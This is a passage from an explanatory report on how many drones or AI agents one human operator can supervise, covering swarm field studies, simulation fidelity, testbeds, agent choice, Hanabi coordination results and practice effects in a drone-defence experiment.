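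Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times directly. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a timed mission in two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and the other with thirteen. Each person used one of four displays: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline with software that carried out key actions unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds.

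Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds when they were waiting in a queue. Adding the measured waits to the formula cut the estimated fan-out in the harder session by between 36%, for the version that acted on its own, and 67%, depending on the display. The people who received recommendations became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and could not control the four they had. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are uncertain. The finding that unnoticed problems caused a large share of the waiting is better supported, because they were the biggest component in both sessions.

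### One person and a hundred robots

The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that tested swarms of drones and ground robots in mock towns on US Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one can. They studied the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where one commander at a time directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset, without seeing the vehicles directly. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked the same to the commander.

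The swarm's own software did most of what an operator would do for a single drone. A commander could order a survey of a building, and a central program would pick suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes and avoided obstacles. A drone with a low battery flew home, and another could take its place. The team had also written and rehearsed mission plans in simulation, so the commander could start a whole phase with one action. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

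The operator had fewer than a hundred things to attend to, because the interface gathered vehicles on the same job into one group. One picture of the interface shows six groups starting a mission. If the operator deals with groups, the fan-out formula should count groups, and six is an ordinary result. One person could direct a hundred robots because the software let a single command cover fifteen or twenty of them.

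Other people also helped the commander by changing batteries, watching the vehicles for safety and relaying radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, describes five roles for people working with that team's swarm, including an operator who turned the mission plan into commands and a "health engineer" who monitored the network and individual vehicles. In these reports, "one person" means the one person giving the swarm its orders.

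Adams and colleagues fitted the commanders with a chest strap and a microphone. Software estimated workload every five seconds from signals such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that level, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues write in the abstract that estimates crossed the threshold "frequently", which is consistent with the low total because, as Adams explained, overload lasted only a few minutes at a time. Even so, a commander may miss something important in those few minutes.

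The estimates are weak. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably the heaviest kind in this job, using an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter failed on every shift. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped to build the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours every week. The study shows that two experts could direct a swarm of this size, but not what a newly trained soldier could do. Nobody increased the number of agents until the experts failed, so the study did not find their limit.

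### What the services report now

Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, was much less confident when he discussed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) at a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes his warning that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. He wanted the pilot's decisions to become as intuitive as using a phone. The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs one pilot will direct, but past proposals range from three to eight.

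The formula suggests why Cropsey may be right, though he gave a warning rather than a measurement. The formula assumes the operator has no other task, but a fighter pilot also has to fly an aircraft. If flying takes half the pilot's attention and each CCA needs 20 seconds of attention at a time, each of three CCAs would have to operate alone for 100 seconds between turns. With eight, each would have to operate alone for five minutes, even if no two ever needed help at once. The OFFSET commanders, by contrast, sat in a room and had only the swarm to command.

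In October 2025 Col. Dave Lamborn, who commands a brigade of the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, described a different kind of limit, saying that tests had shown "an upper level of useful number of devices" for small units. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) reports that Lamborn wanted drones no lower than the platoon, which has about three dozen soldiers. He said squads already had enough to do, and batteries and charging stations had been a serious burden in the jungle. Brig. Gen. Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division described a similar trade-off between carrying ammunition and carrying batteries by helicopter.

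Better autonomy would not remove this limit, because somebody still has to carry and charge the drones. A study that measures only the person at the screen will miss it. If soldiers in the real unit will have to swap batteries, answer the radio or keep watch, the simulation should give participants those jobs or equally demanding ones.

### Finding the limit in simulation

A study team can use a calculated estimate to choose which numbers of agents to test first. If the estimate is five, for example, the team might test every number from three to nine. Ten runs of a hundred seconds at each of these seven numbers would take each participant nearly two hours, not counting breaks.

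As the number of agents rises, the team's overall result may hold up for some time after the operator has begun to struggle, since capable agents cover for an operator who is falling behind. The simulator's log should show the strain earlier. The researchers need to decide beforehand what counts as an agent needing help, such as a drone that has moved more than 200 metres from where it should be, and then watch for three signs:

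- **Late responses.** The time from the start of the need to the operator's first command grows. The slowest tenth of responses will usually show this before the average does.
- **Unattended agents.** Some agents need help and never get it, or get it too late to matter. The log should separate cases where the operator was busy elsewhere from those where the operator was idle and had not noticed, because only the first kind calls for fewer agents or shorter interactions. The second calls for a better display.
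- **Dropped tasks.** The operator stops doing part of the job, such as answering the duty officer or checking one side of the perimeter. People often do this without saying so, and the remaining agents may then look well supervised.

Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. They regard this as realistic but laborious, because each team size needs many runs. Performance can also level off because the task has no work left for extra robots. For example, five drones may be no better than three at stopping a single intruder, even if the operator has attention to spare. The scenario must therefore contain enough work for the largest team.

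The order in which people see swarms of different sizes can bias estimates of how many agents one person can direct. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. When a clip had a few more drones than the last, workload ratings tended to be the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a small decrease, they tended to be the same or higher. These effects on workload faded when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after an increase and improved after a decrease.

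The effects were modest, and the task involved only watching. Still, a study that always adds one agent at a time may make each team size feel easier than it would to an operator who faces it without warning. Some participants should therefore work through the sizes in descending or mixed order, and a few runs should jump from a small team to a large one, as happens when a colleague drops out and hands over their agents.

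The final number should be lower than the most agents that people managed to direct. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo combined an experiment with a simulation of several operators and found evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. If late responses first appear at six agents, the team might settle on four or five, then test that number again with one agent failing in the busiest minute.

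## Choosing the simulation and the agents in it

An operator who can direct five drones in one simulator may manage only three in another, because the result depends on how the simulated drones move, what the screen shows and how often things go wrong. The study team therefore has to choose the simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real task. A more detailed simulator costs more, takes longer to learn and allows fewer runs, so the team should add detail only where the research question depends on it.

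### Three kinds of fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely the simulated vehicles, sensors and surroundings behave like real ones. Interface fidelity is how closely the displays and controls match the real ones. Decision fidelity depends on whether operators face the same choices as in the real job, with the same information and the same time to choose.

The airport simulator shows drones as dots on a flat map. Someone guarding a real airport would probably watch a map too, so the simulator's interface fidelity may be quite good. The flat map is enough for studying whether operators notice a drone heading the wrong way.

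Physical detail matters when it changes how long a command takes to work. Suppose a real drone needs five seconds to turn round but the simulated one turns instantly. In five seconds, an intruder flying at ten metres per second covers 50 metres, five times the distance from which a defending drone can stop it. Operators in the simulator would learn to make corrections later than they could at a real airport, and the study would overestimate how well they would perform there.

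Flying already occupies a fighter pilot's hands, eyes and attention, so testing whether the pilot could also direct three Collaborative Combat Aircraft requires a cockpit simulator rather than a flat map. The simulator needs working flight controls, radio traffic and displays of the right size. If it is bolted to the floor, it does not reproduce the forces of a hard turn, so it can't show whether a pilot could read the agents' messages during one.

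The research team can list everything the simulator simplifies and ask whether each simplification would change what operators decide, or when. Showing aircraft as plain dots probably would not, but a radio link that never fails probably would. Where the team can't tell, it can have a few people do the task with and without the missing detail before paying to add it.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

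Military trainers classify simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment on a mock mission, such as pilots flying jets in an exercise. A virtual simulation puts real people in simulated equipment, such as a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) traces this scheme to a 1991 paper by the US Army general Paul Gorman. The Defense Science Board, which asserted that "everything is simulation except combat", soon adopted it.

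The airport simulator is virtual when somebody sits at the screen and constructive when the drones fly with nobody at the screen. Only the constructive kind can run faster than real time, because a person at the screen needs real time to think.

The scheme has no agreed name for simulated people using real equipment, though some call this "autonomy". An uncrewed jet flown by software would be a good example. Loper and Sitterle instead cite DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software beat an experienced Air Force pilot in a simulated F-16 fight, but this doesn't really fit because the aircraft were simulated too.

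Loper and Sitterle propose recording AI systems separately from people and conventional equipment. Their code has one number each for people, equipment and AI, in that order, with 1 for real, 0 for simulated and 10 for not present. A person in a simulator with a learning agent is coded (1, 0, 1), and the same agent training among simulated people is coded (0, 0, 1). The AI is never coded as simulated, because a copy of the actual software is easier to use than an imitation. Holland and colleagues restated the proposal in 2025.

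The code has two weaknesses for anyone planning a study. First, it counts only AI that keeps learning or adapting, so a session with an airport agent that stops learning once it is trained would be coded (1, 0, 10), the same as a session with no AI. Second, it cannot represent a study in which a hidden person plays the agent, a common way to simulate an AI system that does not exist yet. A study team can extend the code by recording whether the people, the vehicles and the agents were each real, simulated or absent, and whether the agents were still learning.

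Large exercises combine all three kinds of simulation. *Simulating the Whole Picture with distributed Mixed LVC* (Reitz, Seavey and colleagues, 2023) describes one example, Bold Quest, which the US Joint Staff runs to help allied forces coordinate their fire. *Creating Live Virtual Constructive Environments to Evaluate Human and System Resilience* (Balogh, 2023) calls such mixtures the most realistic setting short of actual operations. They are also hard to run, because the organisers have to synchronise clocks and align the map coordinates of real and simulated vehicles. Holland and colleagues add that participants may struggle to tell live aircraft from simulated ones, which lowers their situation awareness. In a workload study, the effects of this confusion would look like effects of working with agents, even though the exercise had caused them.

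A 2024 Pentagon manual on testing AI-enabled systems, quoted by Holland and colleagues, recommends this kind of simulation "to support and augment" live testing and to repeat particular scenarios. The quoted passage does not present simulation as a substitute for live tests.

### How the airport platform works

The airport simulator runs on Cogment, open-source software for training and running AI agents alongside people. The simulated airspace is a square six kilometres on each side, and the drones move in two dimensions with simplified flight behaviour. At the start of each run, the simulator places the five defenders at random within a 200-metre circle near the restricted zone, and the intruder in a similar circle farther out. In the simpler of the two published scenarios, the intruder flies through three fixed waypoints. In the harder one, it flies through a single waypoint that changes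 from run to run.

Researchers set the range, direction and detection chance of every sensor. They also choose whether a drone is given the position of everything, shares its detections with teammates, or has only its own sensors. These settings let them test the same operator with good and poor information. In the published experiments, the radar has a 5% chance of missing the intruder each second, which means about five missed seconds in a 100-second run. If the misses are independent, the radar loses the intruder for three seconds in a row in only about one run in eighty. A real radar might lose a low-flying drone behind a hangar for much longer, so the simulated errors are probably too brief to test how operators cope with a lost track.

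When an operator sets a waypoint, that command takes priority over the agent's, and Cogment switches the drone to a simple program that flies the shortest path to the point. The program doesn't react to the intruder, so the drone can't chase it as the trained agent would while the operator is in charge. Islam and colleagues also describe two higher layers, in which a person or an agent can assign targets to drones or pick out areas of interest. These would let researchers test some of the less hands-on roles without building a new simulator.

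Cogment records what every person and agent does, so researchers can work out response times afterwards. It can also run with or without people. El Moujtahid and colleagues list four uses: recording people as they control the drones, training agents on those recordings, testing people and trained agents together, and letting agents learn while people take part. Runs without people matter because agents need so many attempts to learn. In the simpler scenario, they needed about 3,500 runs to reach their best level, which would take a person nearly 100 hours if each run lasted 100 seconds.

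The operator's screen has a pause button. Researchers can use it for the unannounced freezes of a SAGAT test, but they should remove it from the participants' screens, because an operator who can pause the simulation to think is no longer under time pressure.

The platform leaves out several parts of the real job:

- **Height.** Two drones that cross on the map might in reality be a hundred metres apart vertically.
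- **Hands-on flying.** El Moujtahid and colleagues excluded it because they assume computers will fly better than people.
- **Communication failures.** Messages arrive instantly and without errors.
- **Several intruders.** The software allows them, but the published experiments used one.
- **Other duties.** Nobody phones the operator or asks for a report.
- **Doubt about who is flying.** The only aircraft outside the team is the intruder, and the map shows it in red.

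The last omission is the most serious. One reason to have a person in the team is to recognise a police patrol, but the operator never has to do this in the published scenarios. A study of that ability would have to add harmless aircraft and a way for the operator to identify them.

### Other testbeds

A study team may not need to build its own simulator. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) asked 19 researchers what a test environment for human-AI teams should offer, and 11 answered at least part of the survey. Several said that suitable open-source environments already exist. They also wanted easy data export and automatic transcription of team members' conversations, which are slow to transcribe by hand. The sample is small, but the respondents are the sort of people who use these environments.

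Hybrid Team Tetris, a version of the falling-blocks game from the US Army Research Laboratory, tests how people teach agents (McDowell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2025). It was first presented at a workshop in 2022. The agents play while people watch. When an agent makes a good move, the person watching presses Enter, and the agent learns to make more moves like it. Each person can switch between several games. In the basic set-up, two people train two agents each, and a fifth agent learns from the other four, so one person's bad teaching can spread to an agent that nobody supervises.

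Other versions make the teaching harder. Some add a hidden rule that only certain players or agents know, such as a bonus for clearing a row with more than three yellow squares. This imitates working with an agent that knows something its operator doesn't. Another version speeds the game up and gives each player up to ten games at once. Another introduces new shapes and changes the scoring partway through, so a strategy that worked at the start stops working. McDowell and colleagues chose such a simple game partly because psychologists and AI researchers could both start using it quickly.

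The other testbeds give people more recognisable jobs. Nancy Cooke's group at Arizona State University uses a simulated ground station for a remotely piloted aircraft, where a pilot, a navigator and a camera operator must exchange information to photograph targets. Software can replace the pilot, as it did in the crew whose coordination broke down. In DARPA's rescue task, set in the video game Minecraft, three people with different abilities search a damaged building for victims while software estimates what they know and advises them. Project Aquaticus is a live game of capture the flag between mixed teams of people in motorised kayaks and robot boats, with the people commanding their robots by voice.

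| Testbed | A question it can answer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Airport platform | Is it easier to correct trained agents than to direct every drone? | Flat map, one known intruder, perfect communication |
| Hybrid Team Tetris | Can people keep teaching agents when rules are hidden or change? | Players approve moves but cannot take over; no vehicles or danger |
| Drone-crew environment | How does a crew share information when one member is software? | One aircraft and fixed roles |
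| Minecraft rescue task | Can software tell what a team needs to know and give useful advice? | The software advises but does little itself; gaming skill affects results |
| Project Aquaticus | Will people rely on robots that move around them in a contest? | Needs boats, water and safety staff; weather varies; few runs |
| Full-scale military simulators and exercises | Can trained crews use the agents with their real procedures and equipment? | Expensive, hard to repeat, uneven fidelity |

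The best testbed in the table depends on the purpose. For example, researchers might use the airport platform to compare five ways of displaying an agent's plan, then test only the best two in a full-scale simulator with serving operators.

### Choosing the agent

A scripted agent follows rules that somebody wrote. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) used one in a reconnaissance game in which a person and an agent each fly an aircraft over a flat map. By default the agent flies to the nearest target it has not identified. It favours one quarter of the map only if that quarter has at least seven more unknown targets than the next. The person can leave the agent to itself, set its priorities or send it to a particular point. Because a scripted agent always does the same thing in the same situation, researchers can make it fail exactly when they want. But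 its mistakes are the ones its programmers thought of, and people who learn to handle them may not be ready for the mistakes of a trained agent.

Learned agents find their own way of doing the task. The airport agents gain a point when a drone stops the intruder, lose one when the intruder gets through, and earn small rewards for getting closer to it. Nobody specified how they should fly, so they may do things that are effective but hard to follow. Learned agents also need a great deal of practice or data. *Simulation for Artificial Intelligence Modeling and Assessment* states that getting representative data is often a major obstacle for systems such as an autonomous wingman. A simulator can supply the practice, but the agent then learns the simulator's simplifications along with the task.

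An agent built on a language model can read instructions and talk with the operator, which makes it suitable for studies of planning or advice. But it may take seconds to reply, give different answers to the same question and state falsehoods fluently. Researchers who want to compare operators fairly need to record every reply, because the agent may have behaved differently with each operator.

In a Wizard-of-Oz study a hidden person plays the agent, so researchers can test an ability nobody has built yet, such as an airport agent that proposes a different division of work. The hidden person should see only what the agent would see and follow written rules. Even so, a person understands context that software misses, gets tired and rarely makes the mistakes a machine would. The method can therefore show whether operators want the ability, but it reveals little about how they would cope with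 its failures. Participants believe they are working with software, so an ethics board has to approve the deception and the researchers have to explain it afterwards.

Researchers can also build an agent that passes for a person. *The Design of an Ostensible Human Teammate* (Fox, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) describes one whose response times are drawn from a distribution fitted to people's performance. Timing also matters for agents that don't pose as people. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an online study that let its agents act no more often than a person could. Without such a limit, an agent might do well by being fast, and its performance would then be a poor measure of how well it cooperates.

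A scripted agent is usually the best choice for studying how operators react to a certain kind of error, but a study of whether a particular system is ready for use has to include that system.

### Why a good agent can be a bad partner

Many learned agents improve through self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. Self-play has produced excellent chess and Go players, but it causes trouble in cooperative tasks because the copies can settle on habits that nobody else knows.

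Researchers often study the problem with Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They build five piles together for a maximum of 25 points, and they have a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Two copies of an agent could learn to treat a hint about red as a signal to discard the fifth card. That works well between them, but a person would think the hint was about red cards.

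*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory by Siu, Peña and colleagues, collects published scores that show how much worse agents can do with unfamiliar partners. One agent averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself and 3.0 with partners it had not met in training. A later version scored 24.0 with copies and 21.1 with unfamiliar software partners, but only 9.2 with people. The studies used different test conditions, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the drops are too large for those differences to explain.

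The same thing could happen at the airport. One drone might learn to hang back because, in training, another always approached from the far side. If the operator sends that other drone elsewhere, the first will still hang back, since it can't see its teammates and has no information about the operator. The operator would see a drone doing nothing for no apparent reason.

In 2021 Siu and colleagues tested how people get on with rule-based and learned agents in the game Hanabi. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each of two partners, without knowing which was which, and the researchers counterbalanced the order of the partners. SmartBot followed written rules. Other-Play was a learned agent, trained with a method meant to prevent private habits and prepare it for unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

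Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it understood them better. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot. A person whose hint the agent had ignored complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

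Mental workload was the only direct comparison that did not favour SmartBot. The participants' comments suggest this was because some had given up trying to work with Other-Play and so found it undemanding. A low workload score can therefore mean that an operator has stopped supervising, and researchers should check it against the log of what the operator did.

Participants played three games with each partner and the card shuffles were not controlled, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in score, though its finding about preference is stronger. Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play failed partly because it assumes its partner was trained with the same aim, whereas human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

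### What has changed since the Hanabi experiment

Testing agents with people is slow, so researchers have built software partners that play like people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained theirs on more than 147,000 Hanabi games from an online site. The software first learned to copy the human players. Copying alone fails in positions that the recorded games do not contain, so the software then practised with itself, under a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimised

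$$\text{loss} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\,D$$

where $L_{\text{game}}$ is lower when the software plays better, $D$ measures how far its choices have moved from the copied ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With $\lambda = 0$ this would be ordinary self-play. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the finished partners on their own server, and other researchers must register a test in advance to get 1,000 games with them. This stops anyone from tuning an agent to these particular partners. But the partners represent keen online players who share a set of conventions, not beginners.

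Other researchers vary the conditions in which agents train. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines many kinds of training partner with many versions of the task. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) blocks off some of the situations an agent could meet, which exposes it to a wider range of imperfect partners, and reports good results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives the training partners human limits of perception and movement. These partners behave roughly like real players, though with less variety. A study with people is still to come, and it should also show whether the agents that rank highest with software partners also rank highest with people.

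The largest recent gain in cooperation with unfamiliar partners came from language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules of a game and asked them to write a program that would cooperate with strangers. The models could test each program only with copies of itself, a restriction under which ordinary self-play often produces agents that cooperate poorly with strangers. In one layout of a game where two cooks share a kitchen, earlier self-play agents averaged 172 points with their training partners and 36 with partners from a separate training run. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with copies and 196 with partners from separate runs. In a layout where the cooks must work out a shared signal as they go, the earlier agents dropped from 145 to −81, while the Fable programs scored 174 and 172.

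Researchers had expected this problem to need new training methods, but more capable general models largely solved it in these games. The approach also suits experiments because the finished program is ordinary code that acts quickly and that researchers can read and keep unchanged. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written set of human conventions, and the resulting programs beat earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. Military teams also work from agreed procedures, so a study team could give the agent's developers the same written procedures that its operators learn.

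The partners in these tests were all software. Other-Play also did well with unfamiliar software partners, averaging 22.5 points in published tests, but people disliked playing with it. A high score with software partners is a reason to try an agent with people, and the study team should then measure trust and understanding as well as the result. The 2025 online study is a useful model. Each participant played a four-minute round with each of three agents, then rated workload, trust, coordination, satisfaction and how smoothly the team worked.

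### When the agent changes during the study

A study can last months, and developers may want to replace the agent halfway through. Some agents also change by themselves. Loper and Sitterle point out that a system that keeps learning may not behave tomorrow as it does today.

The safest course is to freeze the agent before the first participant arrives and to store its exact version and settings, along with the simulator's random starting positions. A company may change or withdraw a language model it hosts, so for a long study it is better to use a model whose files the researchers can keep.

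If an update is unavoidable, researchers should first compare the versions without people. Suppose each version flies the same 1,000 airport runs. The old agent fails on 200 and the new one on only 120, but they fail together on just 30. Three-quarters of the new agent's failures are therefore on runs the old one completed. Operators who had learned when the old agent needed help would now be watching for the wrong cases, and the human-AI team might do worse after the update even though the agent had improved.

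People who began with the old version should finish with it. The new version needs new participants, its own familiarisation period and a separate analysis. If the old version still works, some later participants should use it. Otherwise the researchers cannot separate the effect of the update from that of anything else that changed that month, such as the instructor.

When a study examines learning during the session, as Hybrid Team Tetris does, every participant should start with the same saved copy of the agent. The researchers can save each participant's agent again at the end and run it alone later to see how that person's teaching changed it.

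McDowell and colleagues warn that better AI can make findings about today's agents irrelevant before anyone uses them. Researchers can reduce this risk by describing the agent's behaviour as well as naming it, including how often it failed, in which situations and with how much warning. Others can then check whether a newer agent fails in the same ways.

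## Training the operators before measuring them

Researchers can freeze an agent before the first participant arrives, but participants keep learning during the experiment. Someone who sits down at the airport screen for the first time will probably be much better at the job forty minutes later. If the researchers have switched to a new display or a new agent in the meantime, the improvement will look like the effect of the switch. The usual remedy is a familiarisation period, in which operators practise before measurement begins. How long it should last depends on what they have to learn.

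### Interface, dynamics and habits

El Moujtahid and colleagues noted that their airport simulator has a learning curve for people "because of the interface and the dynamics", meaning that people improve with practice even when the system stays the same. They planned to add a "burn-in period" before collecting more data. Operators who work with trained agents also have to learn how the agents behave.

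The interface is probably the quickest part to learn, but it can still confuse people. On the airport screen, the operator selects a drone with the right mouse button and places a waypoint with the left, which is the opposite of many strategy games. About 90% of the participants in the airport study said they were familiar with AI and games, so some may have had to unlearn a habit before they could give a command without thinking.

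The dynamics are how things move in the simulated world. A drone 300 metres from a point on the intruder's path needs 30 seconds to get there. The intruder moves at the same speed, so for the drone to arrive in time, the intruder must still be at least 300 metres short of that point when the operator clicks. People can understand this in a minute, but judging it on a moving map takes practice.

The agents' behaviour is harder to teach because nobody designed it. When a trained drone curves away from the intruder, it may be taking a shortcut to intercept it or going the wrong way, and operators can learn to tell the difference only by watching many runs.

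Researchers should treat knowledge of the interface, the dynamics and the agents' habits as separate skills, because they carry over differently. Someone who has steered all five drones for half an hour already knows the interface and the dynamics when they begin correcting agents. They only have to learn new habits when an agent is replaced, whereas a redesigned screen makes their knowledge of the interface obsolete and leaves the other two skills intact.

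### The power law of practice

Practice speeds people up a great deal at first and then by less and less. Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about the exact shape of the curve. The best-known answer is the power law of practice. If the first trial takes time $T_1$, then trial number $n$ takes

$$T_n = T_1 \, n^{-b}$$

where $b$ sets how fast the person learns. Suppose an operator takes 60 seconds to deal with a drone that has gone astray, and $b$ is 0.3. The tenth response takes about 30 seconds and the fortieth about 20, with no change to the system. Every doubling of practice cuts the time by 19%, so the first ten trials save 30 seconds and the next thirty save only ten more.

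Suppose a study team gives this operator forty trials with an old display and then forty with a new one that is no better. The operator's average response time falls from 27 seconds to 18, a gain of 35% that comes entirely from practice. A familiarisation period of forty trials beforehand would have reduced this false gain to about 15%, but not removed it.

The power law may also be wrong about individuals. According to Evans, Brown and colleagues in *Refining the Law of Practice*, it came from averaging over people who are each better described by an exponential curve, on which every trial closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to their best possible performance. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) gives a mathematical proof that averaging can produce power functions in this way. The two curves can look alike over a short session and then diverge.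 In the example below, the exponential learner has a floor of 18 seconds and closes a tenth of the remaining gap on each trial.

| Trial | 1 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 60 s | 30 s | 20 s | 16 s | 13 s |
| Exponential curve | 60 s | 34 s | 19 s | 18 s | 18 s |

The shape of the learning curve matters when planning a familiarisation period. If the curve is exponential, operators reach a plateau and researchers can see when they have practised enough, whereas if it follows a power law, operators always keep improving a little.

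Both curves assume that improvement is fastest at the start, but often it isn't. A delayed exponential, which allows a slow start before rapid gains, fitted best in a clear majority of the kinds of task that *Refining the Law of Practice* covers. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a similar contrast in four mental tasks between the group averages, which followed the power law closely, and the individual results, which showed a different pattern.

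Averaging across operators hides these sudden improvements. For example, three operators might each take 60 seconds per run until they realise that they must aim ahead of the intruder, and 20 seconds from then on. If one realises this after three runs, another after eight and the third after 25, their average time falls from 60 seconds to 47, then 33, then 20. This looks like steady learning, although each operator improved all at once. A fixed familiarisation period of ten runs would send the third operator into the experiment before they had learned to aim ahead, which the task depends on.

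### The airport experiment

Islam and colleagues wanted to compare how well people, scripted software and trained agents defended the airport, and to find out whether agents learn faster from people. They recruited participants through mailing lists of computing science students at the University of Alberta and of partner companies. The participants' average age was 26.

Participants watched videos about the task and the screen, then steered all five drones in round one and corrected trained agents in round two. After each round of 30 to 40 runs, they filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The researchers first ran only round one, in the simpler scenario, and later ran both rounds in the harder one.

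The scripted drones flew towards the intruder and tried to cut it off or follow it. The trained agents used a neural network to estimate how much reward each possible turn would eventually bring, and took the turn with the higher estimate. After every 100 training runs, the researchers tested the agents on 30 runs, during which the agents did not experiment with other turns. The researchers repeated the training five times and averaged the results.

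| Share of runs in which the defenders won | Simpler scenario | Harder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People steering all five drones | 62% | 64% |
| Scripted drones | 60% | 53% |
| Trained agents alone, after 3,500 runs | about 90% | about 80% |

The scripted drones and the trained agents did worse in the harder scenario, while people did slightly better. Islam and colleagues suggest that people had improved by playing more. If so, people were still learning during the experiment, and the harder task hid how much they improved. If people had lost seven points, as the scripted drones did, they would have scored about 55%, so practice may have raised their score by roughly nine points. The standard deviation of people's scores also fell from 17 points to 7, as it would if the slower learners were catching up.

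#### What the agents learned from people

The researchers then gave new agents recorded runs to learn from alongside their own experience. In each training batch, 30% of the examples came from recordings. A penalty pushed the network to prefer the turn that the demonstrator had made:

$$\text{penalty} = \max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) \right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the network's estimate for turn $a$ in situation $s$, and $a_E$ is the demonstrator's turn. The margin $l$ is zero for the demonstrator's turn and 0.8 for the other. Suppose the demonstrator turned left, and the network's estimates are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right. The penalty is 0.3 plus 0.8 minus 0.5, or 0.6, even though left already has the higher estimate. The penalty is zero only when the estimate for left is at least 0.8 higher than the estimate for right.

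In the simpler scenario, 2,500 recordings of a trained agent cut the training needed to reach 90% from about 3,500 runs to 1,600. Replacing 500 of the agent recordings with recordings of people made no significant difference. In the harder scenario, 500 recordings of people helped about as much as 500 recordings of an agent.

Agents learned much better from recordings of people correcting agents than from recordings of people or agents flying alone. Agents trained on 500 of these recordings passed 80% after 1,000 runs and ended up about 10% better than agents without recordings, which needed several thousand runs to pass 80%. Islam and colleagues think variety is the reason. The drones visited 2,761 more distinct points on the map in the corrected runs than in the runs people flew by themselves, and 4,116 more than in the agents' runs. When a person steps in, the drones go to places where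 the agent would not have taken them, and the agent's own flying covers the rest.

#### What the operators reported

The published test statistics show how consistently participants rated correcting the agents as easier than steering every drone. Each job received 11 ratings, so there are 121 ways to pair a steering rating with a correcting rating. The researchers' test counts the pairs in which correcting was rated easier, with a tie counting as half.

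| NASA-TLX scale | Pairs in which full control had the worse rating |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 93% |
| Frustration | 90% |
| Effort | 88% |
| Performance | 83% |
| Temporal demand | 76% |
| Physical demand | 57% |

If the two jobs had felt the same, every figure would be near 50%, as the one for physical demand is.

### What the design does to these results

The biggest problem is that every operator did the tasks in the same order, steering first and correcting second. They began correcting with at least half an hour of practice at the interface and the dynamics, which probably lowered their workload in round two. Boredom or tiredness may have raised it, and nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the task itself. Correcting probably is easier, since an operator who steps in now and then has less to do than one who steers five drones, but we can't tell from this experiment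 how much easier.

The wording of the questionnaire makes this worse. The researchers changed the standard questions to ask, for example, how mentally demanding the task was "compared to the previous round". After round two, a low answer therefore meant less demanding than steering all the drones. After round one, people had no earlier round to compare with unless they had taken part in the simpler scenario. The percentages in the table above therefore mix a level of workload with a change in it. Hart's warning that people rate a task against whatever they did just before would apply even to the standard wording, but here the researchers explicitly asked for that comparison.

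Of the 30 people who consented, only 11 both provided runs and completed the survey. The dropout can't have created the difference between the two jobs, because the same 11 people rated both, but it does limit who the results describe. If some people left because steering five drones was exhausting, the ratings from those who stayed would understate its workload. The 64% success rate would also be higher than an ordinary group would manage if those who stayed were mostly keen players.

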